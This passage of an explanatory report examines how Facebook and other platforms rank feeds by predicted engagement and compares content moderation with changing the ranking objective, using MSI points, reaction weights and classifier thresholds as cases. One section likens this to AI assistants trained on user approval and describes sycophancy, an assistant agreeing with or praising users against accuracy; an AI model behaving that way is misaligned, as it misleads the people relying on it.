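# Content moderation versus changing the ranking objective: what social media shows, and what it implies for AI assistants trained on user approval

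## How feeds are ranked, and two ways to make them less harmful

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or X shows users when they open it. The largest platforms no longer order this list mainly by time. Software called a recommender system selects and ranks the items, largely by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, like, comment, reshare or keep watching.

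Researchers, journalists and some of the companies' own staff have blamed this sorting for spreading misinformation, hostility and clickbait. The companies have tried two kinds of remedy. One is content moderation, in which they remove particular posts or accounts, show them to fewer people or label them. The other is to change the ranking objective, which is the measure the software uses to sort posts. The makers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT have faced a similar choice, because they train the assistants partly on whether people approve of the answers, and this can teach an assistant to flatter.

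### From a thousand posts to one list

Facebook (2021) described its pipeline in an engineering post, using an invented user named Juan. The system first collects the posts that Juan's friends, groups and pages have shared since his last login. It adds older posts he hasn't seen, and some he has seen that his friends have since started discussing. The average user has more than 1,000 posts a day waiting. Facebook then runs what it calls integrity processes, which determine whether any measure against harmful content applies to a post. A lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500, the main pass scores each of those separately, and a last pass adds variety so that Juan doesn't get one video after another. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description the company updated in June 2026, has the same steps and the same figure of about 500.

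The main pass uses a weighted sum:

score = w₁·p(like) + w₂·p(comment) + w₃·p(reshare) + …

Each p is the estimated chance that this user will take that action on seeing this post. Each w is a weight, which the company multiplies by that chance. If Juan almost never comments, p(comment) is near zero for him and the comment term hardly matters, whatever its weight. Meta staff give the same basic formula for Instagram in *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They call it a value model and mention that the deployed version also multiplies some groups of terms together.

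Besides likes, Facebook's current system predicts how likely a user is to scroll past a post, and how long they would stay on an outside website after following a link. Some terms predict survey answers instead. An item-level survey asks a user about one specific post, for instance whether it was worth their time, and a model then predicts how everyone else would have answered. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) confirms that the company combines survey predictions with predictions of behaviour. The survey predictions are rough, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers on one platform. It adds that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments on top of the core sum.

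*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes estimating users' reactions (the p's) as a forecasting task and setting what each reaction is worth (the w's) as a judgment by the platform. For example, in the ranking weights it published in August 2026, X, formerly Twitter, cut the weight on replies from 13.5 to 5.0. A cut like that doesn't change how accurate the forecasts are, but it makes each reply count for less in the ranking, which reduces the reward for provoking replies.

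Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), gives a practical reason for building the sum out of engagement. A company may care about revenue, contented users or even civic health, but software can't use those goals to choose which post to show one person at one moment. It can use engagement, because every post on the screen yields feedback within seconds. Engagement is only a proxy, though, and sometimes an imprecise one. On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance of a like and the viewer's own past rate of liking, so a good part of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits and has little to do with the post.

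### Four senses of "maximize"

The claim that Facebook maximizes engagement can mean several things, and some may be true while others are false. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of platform staff and academics who met for a daylong workshop, distinguish four levels of objective.

| Level | What it is | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | The totals that a team or the whole company tries to raise | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
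| Holdout goal | The gain over 6 to 12 months against a holdout, a random group of users who don't receive the new features | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch test | The result, usually after 1 to 2 weeks, that decides whether a feature ships | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Scoring formula | The quantities inside the weighted sum | Predicted click, predicted quality |

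The ranking objective belongs to the bottom row, but the rows above influence it. At Instagram, an automated search sets most weights, rather than engineers' judgment, by tuning them against a few top-level metrics. For most of the changes that Chen and colleagues studied, the main measure was sessions, meaning separate visits to the app. It seems to follow that an engineer who lowered a weight to make the feed more civil, while the team's goals stayed the same, would have to defend the new value again at every round of tuning.

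A ranking change can pass a launch test even if it reduces time spent. Instagram launched a ranking term based on the chance that a viewer asks for more posts like a recommended one because it raised a measure of interest in posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.63%, even though time spent on the feed fell by 0.118%. Launch results can also fade. Another term launched after raising sessions by 0.066%, but after eight weeks of retuning around it, its effect on sessions was indistinguishable from zero in a new experiment. A remedy's results in a two-week test may therefore differ from its results against a one-year holdout.

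### One test for two remedies

A measure is content moderation if it judges particular items, and a change to the ranking objective if it alters what every item is rewarded for.

As an invented example, suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. A friend's dog photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. A post insulting the mayor has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 and ranks above the photo.

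Moderation can demote a post that the company judges harmful or borderline by lowering its score. Here, a classifier flags the insult and the system cuts its score. Halving the score gives 0.325, which still ranks above the dog photo, but a 60% cut gives 0.26, which ranks below it. Instead of demoting the insult, the company could lower the comment weight from 10 to 2. The dog photo would then score 0.22 and the insult 0.17.

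Both remedies produce the same order for these two posts, but not for others. An insult with the same chances of a like and a comment, but in a language the classifier handles badly, keeps its score of 0.65 under demotion. The lower comment weight reduces that score to 0.17 without a classifier. If a neighbour's post asking which plumber to call has the same chances, demotion leaves it alone, but the new weight lowers its score as much as the insult's. Moderation therefore has no effect on harmful posts it fails to detect, while a new objective also lowers harmless posts whose predicted engagement matches that of harmful ones. The new weight also changes what pages should write to get reach, whereas demotion changes this only for pages that expect the classifier to catch them.

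Demotion happens within the ranking system, so it could arguably be classed as a change to the ranking objective. Narayanan calls it a "soft" content moderation technique, but also observes that using scores for things like hate speech in ranking blurs the line between moderation and recommendation. This report counts demotion as moderation because it leaves the objective, with its p's and w's, unchanged, and a post that the classifier misses gets the same score as before. A "soft" technique can still have a large effect. In a simplified simulation of a post spreading through a network, Narayanan found that a 10% cut in the chance of users seeing the post barely changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. He warns against reading much into the specific figures, but the abruptness of the change matters for anyone deciding how strongly to demote posts.

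Chen and colleagues, engineers at Instagram, use "demotion" more loosely, to include a penalty that grows as a post's predicted engagement falls further below a baseline, such as the typical level among competing posts. That penalty applies to any post and involves no judgment of harm, so it is part of the ranking objective.

Quality terms are harder to classify as either demotion or a change to the objective. A quality term scores the item itself, for example as informative or as clickbait, regardless of who is viewing it. The score may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on human labels, or a hand-written rule. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in ranking. This kind of term changes the objective, because any post can gain reach through it and writers can aim for it. A penalty that affects only the posts a classifier marks as clickbait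 works like demotion, even if it is a term in the same formula. How much of the feed a term affects is therefore a better guide than how it appears in the code, but that is a matter of degree.

Some changes clearly alter the ranking objective. One is giving weight to predicted survey answers, which scores every post more on what users say they want to see (their stated preference) and less on what they click. Another is bridging-based ranking, which favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. In a simple illustration from *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023), engagement-based ranking lifts a post for a user when similar users liked it, regardless of what everyone else thought, while bridging-based ranking puts the post that both political sides liked at the top. No one has to declare any post harmful. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that optimizing more for bridging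 means, by definition, optimizing less for engagement, but they leave open how badly the two conflict in practice.

### How approval trains an assistant

A company that builds an AI assistant starts with a language model that can continue any text, then trains it on judgments of its answers. Typically, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and users of the finished product give answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. People can't judge every answer the assistant writes during training, so the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, usually fitted so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is r(A) − r(B). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the assistant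 writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable, generally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Companies seldom train on approval alone; they also reward answers that pass automatic checks, such as code that runs.

The reward therefore has the same role in an assistant as the ranking objective has in a feed. It is largely a forecast of how people will react, the company decides how much each signal counts, and whatever wins favourable reactions becomes more common. If raters and users like being told they are right, the reward model will learn that too, and the result is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise users when accuracy or their interests call for something else. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 over this behaviour. The two remedies also carry over, since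 a company can catch particular flattering answers or change what training rewards. Ovadya and Thorburn list large language models, alongside feeds and search engines, among the systems that allocate people's attention. The timing differs, however, because a feed's formula runs each time someone opens the app, while an assistant's reward acts during training. On Instagram, a configuration change can add a term to the formula within hours and remove it as quickly. An assistant's reward has already shaped the model by the time a user reads an answer, and correcting the model generally means more training.

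### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what outsiders know about these remedies at Facebook comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former member of its Civic Integrity team, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which a consortium of news organizations reviewed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described a mix of presentations, research studies, discussion threads and strategy memos. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the full set at more than 1,300 documents. Gizmodo published many of them in batches after redaction and review, and held others back over privacy or security. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab built a searchable archive, FBarchive, from a copy of the leak it received anonymously. According to The Journalist's Resource, FBarchive opened to the public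 in October 2023 and holds roughly 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, starting from 2016.

These papers contain results that no company would volunteer, including failed experiments. But they were selected by one employee of one company, who worked on an integrity team and so probably saw more problems than a colleague in advertising would have. Many are conversations on Facebook's internal discussion board, as New America's *Meta's Missteps* points out, and a thread records what an employee thought or proposed, which may not be what the company did. Readers get screenshots without the underlying data, so they can't rerun an analysis. Narayanan found few documents about the scoring weights from after the first half of 2020. The workshop behind the paper by Cunningham and colleagues covered later years and other companies, and its 18 participants included staff of seven major platforms.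 But outsiders can't check the findings that the paper attributes only to "one platform".

Outside audits get little or no help from the company, and some rely on reading published code. Twitter released its recommendation code in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* analyzed that code and warned that platforms adjust their weights often, so a published table of weights soon goes out of date. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined about 615,000 lines and repeatedly found places where the running code depends on something missing from the release. The repository lacked weights, thresholds, experiment settings and the prompts for language models. X has published ranking weights at other times, but code and weights from different dates don't fully describe the system.

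Other audits study the feed's output. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* tested Twitter's algorithm this way and found that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected for them. Such a result shows how the whole system affects the people in the sample, but not which term in the ranking objective is responsible.

Randomized experiments are better for establishing cause and effect. Platforms run them constantly, and around the 2020 US election academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users. Their main limit is that they measure only how viewers respond. If a small share of users gets a different feed, publishers have no reason to write differently, so the experiment misses how a platform-wide change would affect the supply of posts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large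 ranking changes have typically shifted measures of broad attitudes, such as polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks, but they caution against treating such null results as proof that platforms have no effect. Narayanan argues that comparing two groups of users assumes that what happens to one doesn't affect the other. Damage to an institution such as an election affects both groups equally, so the comparison would not detect it however long the experiment ran.

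Researchers can also rearrange a live feed without the company's cooperation, by using a browser extension. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) lists the usual manipulations in these experiments: moving posts up, moving them down and editing their content. The method can test an objective that no platform has agreed to try, but it only reaches people who install the extension, generally misses the phone apps, and can reorder only the posts that the platform has already picked. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants re-ranked tweets from their own feeds by values they chose, and the resulting order had no correlation with the engagement-based one. The paper takes this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That may be right, but the finding is about what people pick when they are given a set of values to choose from, and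 they might not keep reading the feed they designed.

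## Facebook's switch to meaningful social interactions, and its later repairs

On 11 January 2018, Facebook announced that its main feed would favour posts that set off conversations among friends and family over videos and articles from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the reason was well-being, citing research in which passively consuming media was worse for people than interacting with others. He expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Staff called the new ranking measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Because it applied to every post, it was a change to the ranking objective rather than a form of moderation.

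Facebook had another, less publicized reason for the switch. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal report by Hagey and Horwitz based on leaked documents, describes the company's worry that users were posting and interacting less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and original posts, such as a paragraph and photo about a dog's death, had been falling for years. Teams studied the problem but "never really figured out why metrics declined", a data scientist wrote in 2020. They came to suspect that professional video was part of the cause.

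The two reasons, improving well-being and getting people to comment again, are compatible, and an employee linked them in an internal training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But an angry argument with 200 comments gets people commenting again while probably failing to improve their well-being, and the measure Facebook built couldn't distinguish it from a conversation that did both.

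### Turning "meaningful" into points

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a 2021 CNN report by Metz, describes how staff put the first version together in just over a month at the end of 2017. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Staff also reviewed experiments in which some posts had received slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write in response. The points therefore reflected both what people called meaningful and what would get them to post.

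For the first half of 2018, the scale was:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two accounts agree, except that Hagey and Horwitz give 30 points for an RSVP. "Significant" meant containing at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that reflected how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

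Both a five-word insult and a five-word congratulation met the definition of "significant". Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research nonprofit, told Metz that the surveys looked quite limited because Facebook doesn't seem to have asked people about the content of posts or comments. Many of the people surveyed put a low value on having their posts reshared, since they saw this as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a reshare with a few words added counted as much as a thoughtful reply.

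### A wedding photo and a tax row

Suppose Anna posts a wedding photo, which gets 100 likes, 20 "love" reactions and 4 significant comments. Her cousin Ben posts an article attacking a new property tax, which gets 20 likes, 40 "angry" reactions, 10 plain reshares and 30 significant comments. If everyone involved is a friend of the person posting, and friends have a multiplier of 1, the totals are:

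photo = 100×1 + 20×5 + 4×30 = 320

article = 20×1 + 40×5 + 10×5 + 30×30 = 1,170

The article is 850 points ahead of the photo. If an angry reaction is worth nothing and all else stays the same, the article drops to 970 points and is still 650 ahead. Comments alone put it 780 points ahead (900 against 120), which is more than the remaining gap, so removing the reward for anger barely changes the reward for argument.

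The multiplier can affect a post's total more than the weight of the angry reaction does. If the people responding to Ben are all strangers to him, the article's total falls to 351, barely above the photo. In that case, setting the angry reaction's weight to zero does change the order, because the article drops to 291. So this kind of repair changes the order only of posts whose totals are already close.

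Facebook counted these points after people had interacted with posts, and used them to measure whether its feed was succeeding. The feed has to choose posts before anyone has commented, so it ranked them on predictions of the same actions. In terms of the four levels of objective described earlier, MSI was a goal for teams and a test for launches, and the predicted comments, reactions and reshares in the scoring formula served that goal. The formula's weights didn't have to match the points exactly, although most reporting on the leaked papers treats them as the same numbers.

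### More comments, worse posts

The change worked by the measures that worried executives. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Time spent fell, they write, as Zuckerberg had predicted. But according to a November 2019 research note that Metz describes, time spent looking at the feed rose during 2018, as did revenue and daily users. The two findings may concern different things, time on Facebook as a whole and time in the feed, but nobody outside the company can confirm this without the data.

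The gains varied by country and didn't last. By April 2018, Facebook had found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a mix of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. Metz reports that by early 2019 the ranking team no longer saw MSI as a useful way to get people to visit the app more often.

The evidence on whether users liked the new feed is mixed. According to Hagey and Horwitz, many users thought their feeds had got worse when data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2018 holdout test in which MSI ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those on the new ranking and those in a six-month holdout. This is disappointing because well-being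 was the public reason for the change, though most ranking changes fail to move such broad measures.

The holdout is the better test of how the new ranking affected viewers. A general decline in Facebook's quality would affect both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them. But people in the holdout also saw posts by publishers and politicians who had adapted to the new ranking, so the comparison wouldn't show any damage to what people posted.

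Much of what staff found does concern the supply of posts. In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that divisive posts were now doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or fighting about race. Self-care articles and animal stories struggled. Peretti had a stake in this, because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13% in the first half of the year. But an internal analysis that November backed part of his complaint. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and the analysis's author found the same pattern among 13 other popular publishers and domains. Researchers also wrote in internal memos that "misinformation, toxicity,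 and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

Political parties also changed what they posted. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers who had visited Europe reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had shifted from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the new algorithm. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021). Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

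The Polish figure, the best-known number in the affair, is an estimate by one unnamed party's staff of their own behaviour, and nobody seems to have counted the posts. Politicians who campaign negatively also have a motive to blame an algorithm. But parties in several countries gave the same account, which supports the claim, as does the fact that admitting to 80% negative posts is unflattering.

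Outside data are suggestive at best. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a 2022 paper in the journal Research & Politics. The researchers found that shares of posts by local Republican parties may have doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties by the first half of 2019, even though Democratic parties posted more often. Engagement with Republican pages didn't jump the same way on Twitter. The researchers conceded that they couldn't establish the cause without seeing the algorithm. Meta called the finding implausible because MSI had reduced the amount of public content in the feed, including party posts. But a change can reduce the total reach of public pages and still favour the pages that provoke the most comments.

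Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. In a memo to staff, Facebook added that polarization had fallen in a number of countries where social media use was high. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI wasn't a "sea change", since the feed had counted likes, comments and shares before. All of this may be true, but the company's own data scientists made a narrower claim in the documents. They said that Facebook's weights rewarded publishers and parties for outrage, not that Facebook had divided America, and their claim can be true in a country that was already polarized.

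### The angry reaction goes from five likes to none

The smallest repair has the clearest reported result. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* traces the history of one weight. In 2017 Facebook began counting each of the five reaction emojis ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") as five likes, because choosing an emoji took slightly more effort than tapping "like" and staff saw that as a sign of a stronger impression. The company also tended to give very high weights to features it wanted people to adopt. Live video at one point had a weight of up to 600, and Facebook capped it at 60 after the Capitol riot of January 2021.

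An employee warned before the change that a fivefold weight might favour controversial posts. Facebook cut the weight to four in 2018. The next year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. Zuckerberg had publicly suggested that people could use the angry face to show they disliked something, but the ranking system responded by showing them more of the same.

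In 2019 staff proposed cutting the weights of the reactions most common on bad posts. They argued that this would be an easy fix, with "fewer policy concerns" than detecting toxic comments. But executives weren't comfortable giving different emotions different values. Some staff also defended anger as a core human emotion that protest movements against corrupt regimes might need. At the last minute, the company dropped a plan to extend the changes worldwide.

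In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it decided to lower "angry" to zero and raise "love" to two. Facebook also considered public perception. Metz quotes a proposal from July 2020 whose writers had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

After the weight went to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Nieman Lab (2021), which covers journalism, repeated the Post's conclusion that there was no trade-off between reducing this content and keeping users active. I would put this more weakly, because neither account gives the size of the drop, as a published trial normally would, and the weight was changed along with other things.

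Facebook also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments. Until then, a single full stop posted as a comment had counted as much as 15 likes, and people trying to game the system had noticed this.

### Was anger ever a large part of it?

Several writers thought the story about anger was misleading. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Post's headline suggested Facebook had singled out anger, when "love" had exactly the same weight. Reason, a libertarian magazine, pointed out that users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times, and "angry", the least used reaction, only 429 million times.

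The objection is right about the totals. At five points each, a week's angry reactions would come to about 2.1 billion points, against 55 billion for love and 63 billion for likes. That is under 2% of the three combined, and counting comments would make the share even smaller. Techdirt does wrongly say that Facebook cut only anger to four points in 2018. The Post reports that Facebook cut all the reactions together, and Metz also reports that they still had equal weights in December 2019. Executives were still debating whether to treat emotions differently, which suggests they had not yet done so.

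But the feed ranks posts one at a time, and angry reactions cluster on particular posts. In the invented example, they make up 200 of the tax article's 1,170 points, or 17%, and none of the photo's. A signal can therefore be trivial across Facebook and still lift the posts that staff were most worried about. This may also explain why the repair didn't reduce how much people used the site: it removed a tiny share of all points, and the posts that lost reach were disproportionately bad ones.

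The same reasoning suggests that the result won't carry over to comments, which earned far more points and which Facebook had introduced MSI to revive. For comments, the company mostly narrowed what counted. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal plan to filter engagement bait, bullying and excessive comments out of the MSI metric. Filtering out bullying requires recognizing it, so this repair makes the ranking objective depend on a judgment that moderators also have to make.

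### Asking people, and counting their dislikes

Answers to a direct question are less ambiguous than an angry-face reaction, and Facebook had surveyed people about individual posts since at least 2015. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) described asking people whether they would rather see a given viral post or other posts. If most people preferred something else to a viral hoax, for example, the hoax would appear lower in feeds. This covered only a handful of unusually popular posts. According to Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019), the company began using surveys in May 2019 to find links that people considered worth their time, and extended this to photos and videos in August.

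The approach can reduce misinformation without a fact-checker. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 15-day test in 2020 in which Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%. Fifteen days is too short for publishers to adapt, so the drop reflects a different selection from the same supply of posts. The longer-run effect could be larger if publishers start writing posts that people consider worth their time, or smaller if they find ways to raise their predicted survey scores without doing so.

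Survey results depend heavily on the question. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and staff from several platforms said they had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose another question, whether a post was "good for the world", because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention. A survey chosen that way is partly a form of content moderation, because the company picked the question to support a judgment it had already made. Using the survey may still be a good idea, but the company can't then claim that it is simply giving people what they asked for.

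In 2019 Facebook asked people whether a comment was high or low quality and trained a model on the answers. Higher ratings were associated with less bullying and incivility. Models using the survey also reportedly performed well in languages other than English, a practical advantage over harmful-content classifiers, which are often weak in those languages.

Another repair used signals of dislike, such as people pressing the X in the corner of a post to hide it. Pressing the X is much harder to misread as enthusiasm than choosing an angry face. Facebook used these signals to build a model that predicted how likely a viewer was to dislike a post, and included the prediction in its ranking. Compared with a control group, viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common. People's ratings of posts as worth their time rose by 3.3%, and their ratings of posts as leading to useful political discussions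 rose by 4.3%.

This signal is weak because it is scarce. People use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, so a small, organized group could skew the signal by pressing X on its opponents' posts, and some platforms cap such signals for that reason. Facebook had some success looking for dislikes from a diverse set of people, which are harder for one faction to produce. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how the survey or the dislike model affected comments or visits, so any loss of engagement from these repairs is unknown.

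### The reward for long chains of sharing

Facebook estimated how a viewer would respond to a post, including by commenting or resharing, and also how much commenting and sharing would follow as the post passed from that viewer to others. Staff called the second estimate downstream MSI. It raised the score of a post predicted to spread widely, even if the viewer had no special interest in it.

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed slowing "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. He argued that harmful posts could go viral before Facebook caught them, a problem that more accurate moderation can't solve. Data scientists later found in early tests that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

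The integrity team wanted to go further and remove downstream MSI for other kinds of posts. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, put the proposal to Zuckerberg and wrote in April 2020 that he was open to testing it, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

MSI was a strange standard for judging this repair, which was supposed to correct the side effects of MSI itself. Downstream MSI was in the formula to produce more comments and reshares, and MSI was largely a count of those, so removing downstream MSI would be expected to lower MSI. Protecting MSI was also not obviously the same as protecting the business, since the ranking team had decided a year earlier that MSI no longer helped to increase visits. Zuckerberg may still have had good reasons to value comments, and the record of the meeting comes from Stepanov, not from him.

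Because Facebook restricted the change to civic and health posts, a classifier first had to identify them. In Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note about countries at risk of violence, staff acknowledged that the civic classifier missed a lot in many of those countries. A political rumour that the classifier failed to recognize kept its full downstream reward. The changed objective therefore had the same limitation as moderation, because it applied only to posts the software could label.

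Facebook staff therefore planned to test removing the downstream reward for sharing from all content in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. The month-long test would cover 4% of users, including a 1% control group, and compare this change with two others, a limit on how fast posts move down a chain of reshares and reduced reach for posts at least two reshares deep. Staff preferred measures that ignore content because they filled gaps left by fact-checkers and classifiers, and because they were easier to defend, since Facebook would be changing how things go viral instead of judging individual posts. Staff also reported that reducing the reach of deep reshares had already cut inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

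### Political posts from 2021 to 2025

Facebook eventually made predicted comments and shares count for less in ranking political posts, a change it had declined to make for the whole feed. In February 2021 it announced tests to reduce political content, and in August it said it was expanding some tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal description of a stronger version, in which Facebook stopped raising a civic post's ranking for predicted comments or shares. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

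With the angry reaction weighted at zero, Ben's tax article has 970 points. Without the points for comments and reshares, it has 20, all from likes. A calm explanation of the same tax, with 30 comments from people asking how much they would owe, loses its comment points too. The rule applies to any post the classifier labels political, whether the comments are an argument or a discussion.

In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 US news organizations and almost 7.9 billion reactions to them. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions per post fell by about 78%, although the outlets hadn't cut back on posting. Reactions to 21 non-news pages, such as sports leagues and shops, rose over the same period. The sharpest drops for news came around mid-2022, when Meta extended the policy to all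 users, and mid-2023, after it stopped showing several political posts in a row and as it blocked news in Canada.

The study is observational, and reactions are only a proxy for how many people saw a post. The comparison with non-news pages makes a general decline of Facebook an unlikely explanation, and the timing is consistent with Meta's changes. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of removing comment and share predictions, because Meta was reducing political content in several ways at once.

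Low-quality outlets had drawn the most reactions per post, especially around elections, and they lost the most. But high-quality outlets lost reactions too, until all of them were at a similarly low level. If Facebook aimed to stop rewarding sensational news, it succeeded largely by showing people less news of any kind. This is a drawback of an objective that demotes a whole subject, and it is much larger than any reported for the angry reaction.

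On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop reducing the reach of political and news content. Talaga and colleagues estimate that average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193, and that only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. Their best estimate is that the rise began in early December, a month before the announcement, though the margin of error includes the announcement date. Their data end five weeks after the announcement. Donald Trump's return to office may also have raised interest in news.

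According to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, the company also told its ranking teams at the same time to stop penalizing misinformation. This second change, to demotions, would have helped low-quality outlets even if Meta had left the ranking of political posts alone.

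## Removing and demoting harmful posts at Facebook

A penalty for misinformation, like the one Meta told its teams to drop in 2025, works only on posts the company's software detects. In 2016 Facebook had little such software and relied mainly on users to report bad posts. It then built classifiers, which learn from posts people have labelled and estimate the probability that a new post breaks a rule, such as the ban on hate speech.

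If that probability is very high, Facebook removes the post automatically. If it is lower, Facebook may show the post to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, defends the high bar for removal in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. He argues that a lower bar would harm people who describe their experience of hate speech or condemn it, because a machine can mistake their posts for hate speech.

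### What a higher threshold costs

Suppose that users publish a million posts, of which 1,000 are hateful. The classifier gives 100 posts a probability above 0.95, and 98 of those are hateful. Another 300 fall between 0.80 and 0.95 (264 hateful), and 500 fall between 0.50 and 0.80 (330 hateful). The other 308 hateful posts score below 0.50, among almost a million harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they show the choice Facebook faces:

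| Threshold for removal | Posts removed | Harmless posts removed | Hateful posts left up | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 900 | 208 | 308 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 38 | 638 | 90.5% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 2 | 902 | 98% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 prevents the removal of 36 harmless posts but leaves up 264 more hateful ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed insult or threat, which a classifier can't determine.

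Human reviewers can soften the trade-off between catching hateful posts and wrongly removing harmless ones. If Facebook automatically removes only the top 100 posts, and reviewers who are wrong one time in ten check the next 300, the reviewers will remove about 238 more hateful posts and 4 harmless ones. Facebook then wrongly removes 6 posts in total instead of 38, and still catches nearly as many hateful ones. The real error rate was probably higher than one in ten. In a November 2018 note on content governance, which the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released with its correspondence, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. They were reviewing over two million items a day, so even one in ten would mean over 200,000 mistakes a day.

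### Why 3–5% and 0.05% can both be true

In mid-2019 a senior engineer at Facebook estimated that its automated systems removed posts responsible for 2% of the views of rule-breaking hate speech. He thought exceeding 10–20% in the short to medium term would be very difficult without a major change of strategy. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3–5%, and estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of the content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* reports these estimates from internal documents reviewed by the Wall Street Journal.

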